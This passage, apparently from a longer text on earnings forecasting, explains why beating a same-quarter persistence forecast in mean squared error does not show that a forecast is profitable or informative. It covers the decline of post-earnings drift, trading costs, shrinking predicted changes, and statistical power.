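The data behind this debate end in 1986. Martineau's *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift* examines US announcements up to 2019 and finds that prices now adjust almost entirely on the day of the announcement. Since 2006, surprises measured against analysts' forecasts have not predicted larger companies' returns over the next 60 trading days. The same has been true since 2016 for microcaps, which are companies below the 20th percentile of size on the New York Stock Exchange.

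At larger companies, earnings surprises measured against the same-quarter persistence forecast predicted later returns only before 1990. At microcaps they still do, but for no more than five days. Larger companies' share prices also responded six times as strongly on the announcement day to surprises measured against analysts' forecasts in 2016–2019 as in 1984–1990.

A forecaster who beats same-quarter persistence today is therefore much less likely to have found something investors overlook than one who did so in the 1980s. Testing whether a forecaster has found such information requires recent stock returns. If the forecaster is a language model, the test must also use earnings announcements made after its training data ends, to avoid look-ahead bias.

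### Returns after costs

Trading costs reduce the profit an investor can make from predictable returns. Suppose each purchase or sale costs 0.25% of its value. Buying one group of companies and selling another short, then closing both positions, takes four trades, which cost 1% in total. The 1.32% return Bernard and Thomas found at the first announcement would shrink to 0.32%, and the 0.70% return at the second would become a loss of 0.30%. Fees for borrowing the shares to sell short would lower both returns further.

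The remaining drift is also hard for most investors to profit from. Martineau finds it mainly among microcaps with no analyst coverage, which are expensive to trade. Microcaps make up about 61% of US stocks but only 3.2% of the market's total value, so an investor with a lot of money would push up the prices while buying.

A convincing test of whether an investor could profit from a forecast would use prices at which the investor could have traded after the forecast was ready. It would subtract all costs and compare the result with a simple alternative of similar risk, such as holding the same kinds of shares throughout. Elend and colleagues reported no returns, so their 30% cut in MSE is not evidence that an investor could have profited from the networks.

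A forecaster could make money without having a lower average error than persistence, for example by spotting a few collapses that other investors miss while being slightly worse in ordinary quarters. A forecast that beats persistence can also lead to a loss. The retailer may report earnings of 0.49, well above the 0.44 of a year earlier, but its shares may fall because investors had expected 0.52. A model that forecast exactly 0.49 would have beaten persistence, but someone who bought the shares because the forecast was above last year's figure would have lost money.

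### When a forecast fails to beat persistence

Failing to beat persistence in a test shows that the forecast, used exactly as published, was no more accurate than the last reported figure. It does not show that earnings are unpredictable or that the forecast contains no information.

Let c be the actual change in EPS from the figure carried forward, and m the change that a model predicted. Persistence has an MSE equal to the average of c². The model's MSE is:

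average of (c − m)² = average of c² − 2 × average of (c × m) + average of m²

The model therefore beats persistence only if the average of c × m is more than half the average of m², meaning that more than half of the predicted change has to happen, on average. If a model predicts rises of ten cents and EPS rises by four on average, it gets the direction right but does worse than persistence.

Such a forecast is easy to fix by shrinking its predicted changes. Suppose actual changes have a typical size of 20 cents, a model's predicted changes have a typical size of 10 cents, and 40% of each predicted change happens on average. Persistence then has an MSE of 400 squared cents, and the model has an MSE of 400 − 80 + 100 = 420, which is 5% worse. Multiplying every predicted change by 0.4 lowers the model's MSE to 384, which is 4% better than persistence. The forecaster would have to estimate the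 0.4 from earlier years, and a bad estimate could erase the gain. Analysts' long-range forecasts are an obvious candidate for this adjustment, because they lose to persistence mostly by predicting too much growth.

The test may also have been too small. In the eight-quarter example, a true advantage of three basis points would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time. A researcher who reports "no significant difference" should therefore give the range of differences consistent with the data. A range from −1 to +1 basis points is good evidence that the model and the persistence forecast are about equally accurate, but a range from −10 to +15 is too wide to show whether they are.

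If the forecast is still less accurate than persistence after these checks, with a fair error measure and the same information date, persistence is the better choice for anyone who needs a single figure. Because analysts' long-range forecasts have a poor record, Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that investors can reasonably use the random walk in long-term valuations, and that researchers can use it to study companies without analysts. But they warn that its greater accuracy at long horizons would not necessarily improve estimates of a company's value or predictions of its share returns.
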